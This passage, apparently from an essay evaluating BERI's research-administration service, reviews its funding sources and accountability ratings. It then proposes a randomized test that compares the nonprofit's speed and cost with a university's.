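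Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley $775,000 for the InterACT Laboratory and gave BERI $59,400 for the same lab, so 7 percent of the total went through BERI. For the AI standards work connected with Berkeley's cybersecurity center, BERI's share was 78 percent. Open Philanthropy seems to use BERI for small flexible sums in an ordinary lab and for most of the budget when the work is less like ordinary academic research, so it evidently doesn't see BERI as a general replacement for the university.

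BERI's number of funders is weaker evidence of its value than it looks, because the funders didn't all judge BERI independently. Grantable lists nine grantmakers that gave BERI a total of $19.6 million from 2020 to 2024, but some of them, including the largest, pay out money on the advice of other donors.

The website Charity Navigator gives BERI full marks on seven points of accountability for 2024, such as having an audit committee, making no loans to its officers and publishing its tax form. Donors should want all of these, but a charity could meet all seven and still be slow to buy basic equipment.

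Outsiders can also compare BERI's results with the predictions for the following year at the end of its 2020 and 2021 annual reports, and with the goals it published in January 2024. Few charities do this, and it is commendable. The goals would be more useful for judging the service if they included how quickly BERI completes requests.

No funder seems to have publicly explained turning BERI down. That doesn't mean much, since funders rarely publish refusals, and a skeptical funder has little to gain from criticizing a small charity that its colleagues like.

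### A comparison that a funder or department could run

Within a year, a lab with funding through both its university and a nonprofit could produce better evidence than any of this. The InterACT Laboratory has had grants through both, so a lab in its position wouldn't need new funding.

When someone in the lab needs something that either the university or the nonprofit could properly provide, they would write down the request and what they would do without the nonprofit, such as wait for the university, do the work themselves or drop the idea. They should do this before anyone acts on the request, because a researcher who has just had quick help may exaggerate how badly things would have gone without it.

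The lab would then pair similar requests, such as two contractors abroad for about $5,000 each or two purchases from new suppliers, and toss a coin to decide which goes to the university and which to the nonprofit. If people chose instead, they would tend to send the awkward requests to the nonprofit, which would make it look slower than it is. The coin toss has to exclude some requests, such as paying a foreign student whose visa allows work only for the university, and emergencies where the lab can't risk the slower route.

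For each request, the lab should record:

- the dates when the need arose, when the paperwork was complete, and when the person started or the goods arrived
- the hours that the lab, the department and the nonprofit spent on it
- the price and any fees
- any mistakes that somebody had to correct later

If the university refuses a request, the lab should record it as not completed and keep it in the results. The nonprofit's greatest advantage may be that it can handle requests the university refuses, and leaving those requests out would hide this. The lab should also record the university's reason, since getting around a sensible refusal isn't a benefit.

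Speed and cost will often point in different directions. If a request takes d_u days and costs c_u to administer at the university, and takes d_n days and costs c_n at the nonprofit, then a faster but more expensive nonprofit is worth using when a day's delay costs the lab more than

V = (c_n − c_u) / (d_u − d_n).

For example, if the nonprofit takes 6 days and costs $450, and the university takes 26 days and costs $250, the break-even value is $10 for each day saved. Hiring a programmer a day sooner is worth far more than that when a doctoral student is waiting for one, but getting a spare keyboard a day sooner probably isn't. A funder deciding whether to support the nonprofit at all should use its full hourly cost when calculating c_n, and should try to get an equally full figure for the university.

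Twenty pairs would be enough to detect a large difference. If the two routes were equally fast, the nonprofit would be faster in at least 15 of the 20 pairs only about 2 percent of the time. The lab should compare median times, because one purchase that gets stuck for five months could greatly raise an average. University staff have to know about the test because they will be recording their hours. Both they and the nonprofit's staff may work faster while it lasts.

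The lab and the funder should agree in advance on what would count against the nonprofit. The clearest failure would be that it isn't faster, measured from when a request arrives rather than when someone first opens the email. Another would be that it is three weeks faster but, according to the lab's notes, nearly all the requests could have waited without harm.

A nonprofit can also be fast because it skips necessary checks. If it pays contractors within two days without checking whether they are legally employees, it may get a bill for back taxes years after the test ends. An accountant or employment lawyer should therefore review a sample of files from both institutions.

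Even if the nonprofit does better than the university's current process, it could still be the wrong thing to fund. BERI's estimated administrative costs for 2024 would have paid for about three administrators at $140,000 each. A university administrator normally works only for that university, but if ten of BERI's groups were on one campus, one administrator there might do as well as BERI. The funder could pay for such an administrator in the second half of the year and see whether the university's times fall to match the nonprofit's.

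Finally, the notes would provide a check on BERI's survey. If the survey is right and the lab is typical, people would write on about 14 of the 40 requests that they would otherwise drop the idea. If they write this on only two or three, the nonprofit is mainly saving researchers time, and the funder should compare its cost with the value of that time instead of crediting the nonprofit with the research.
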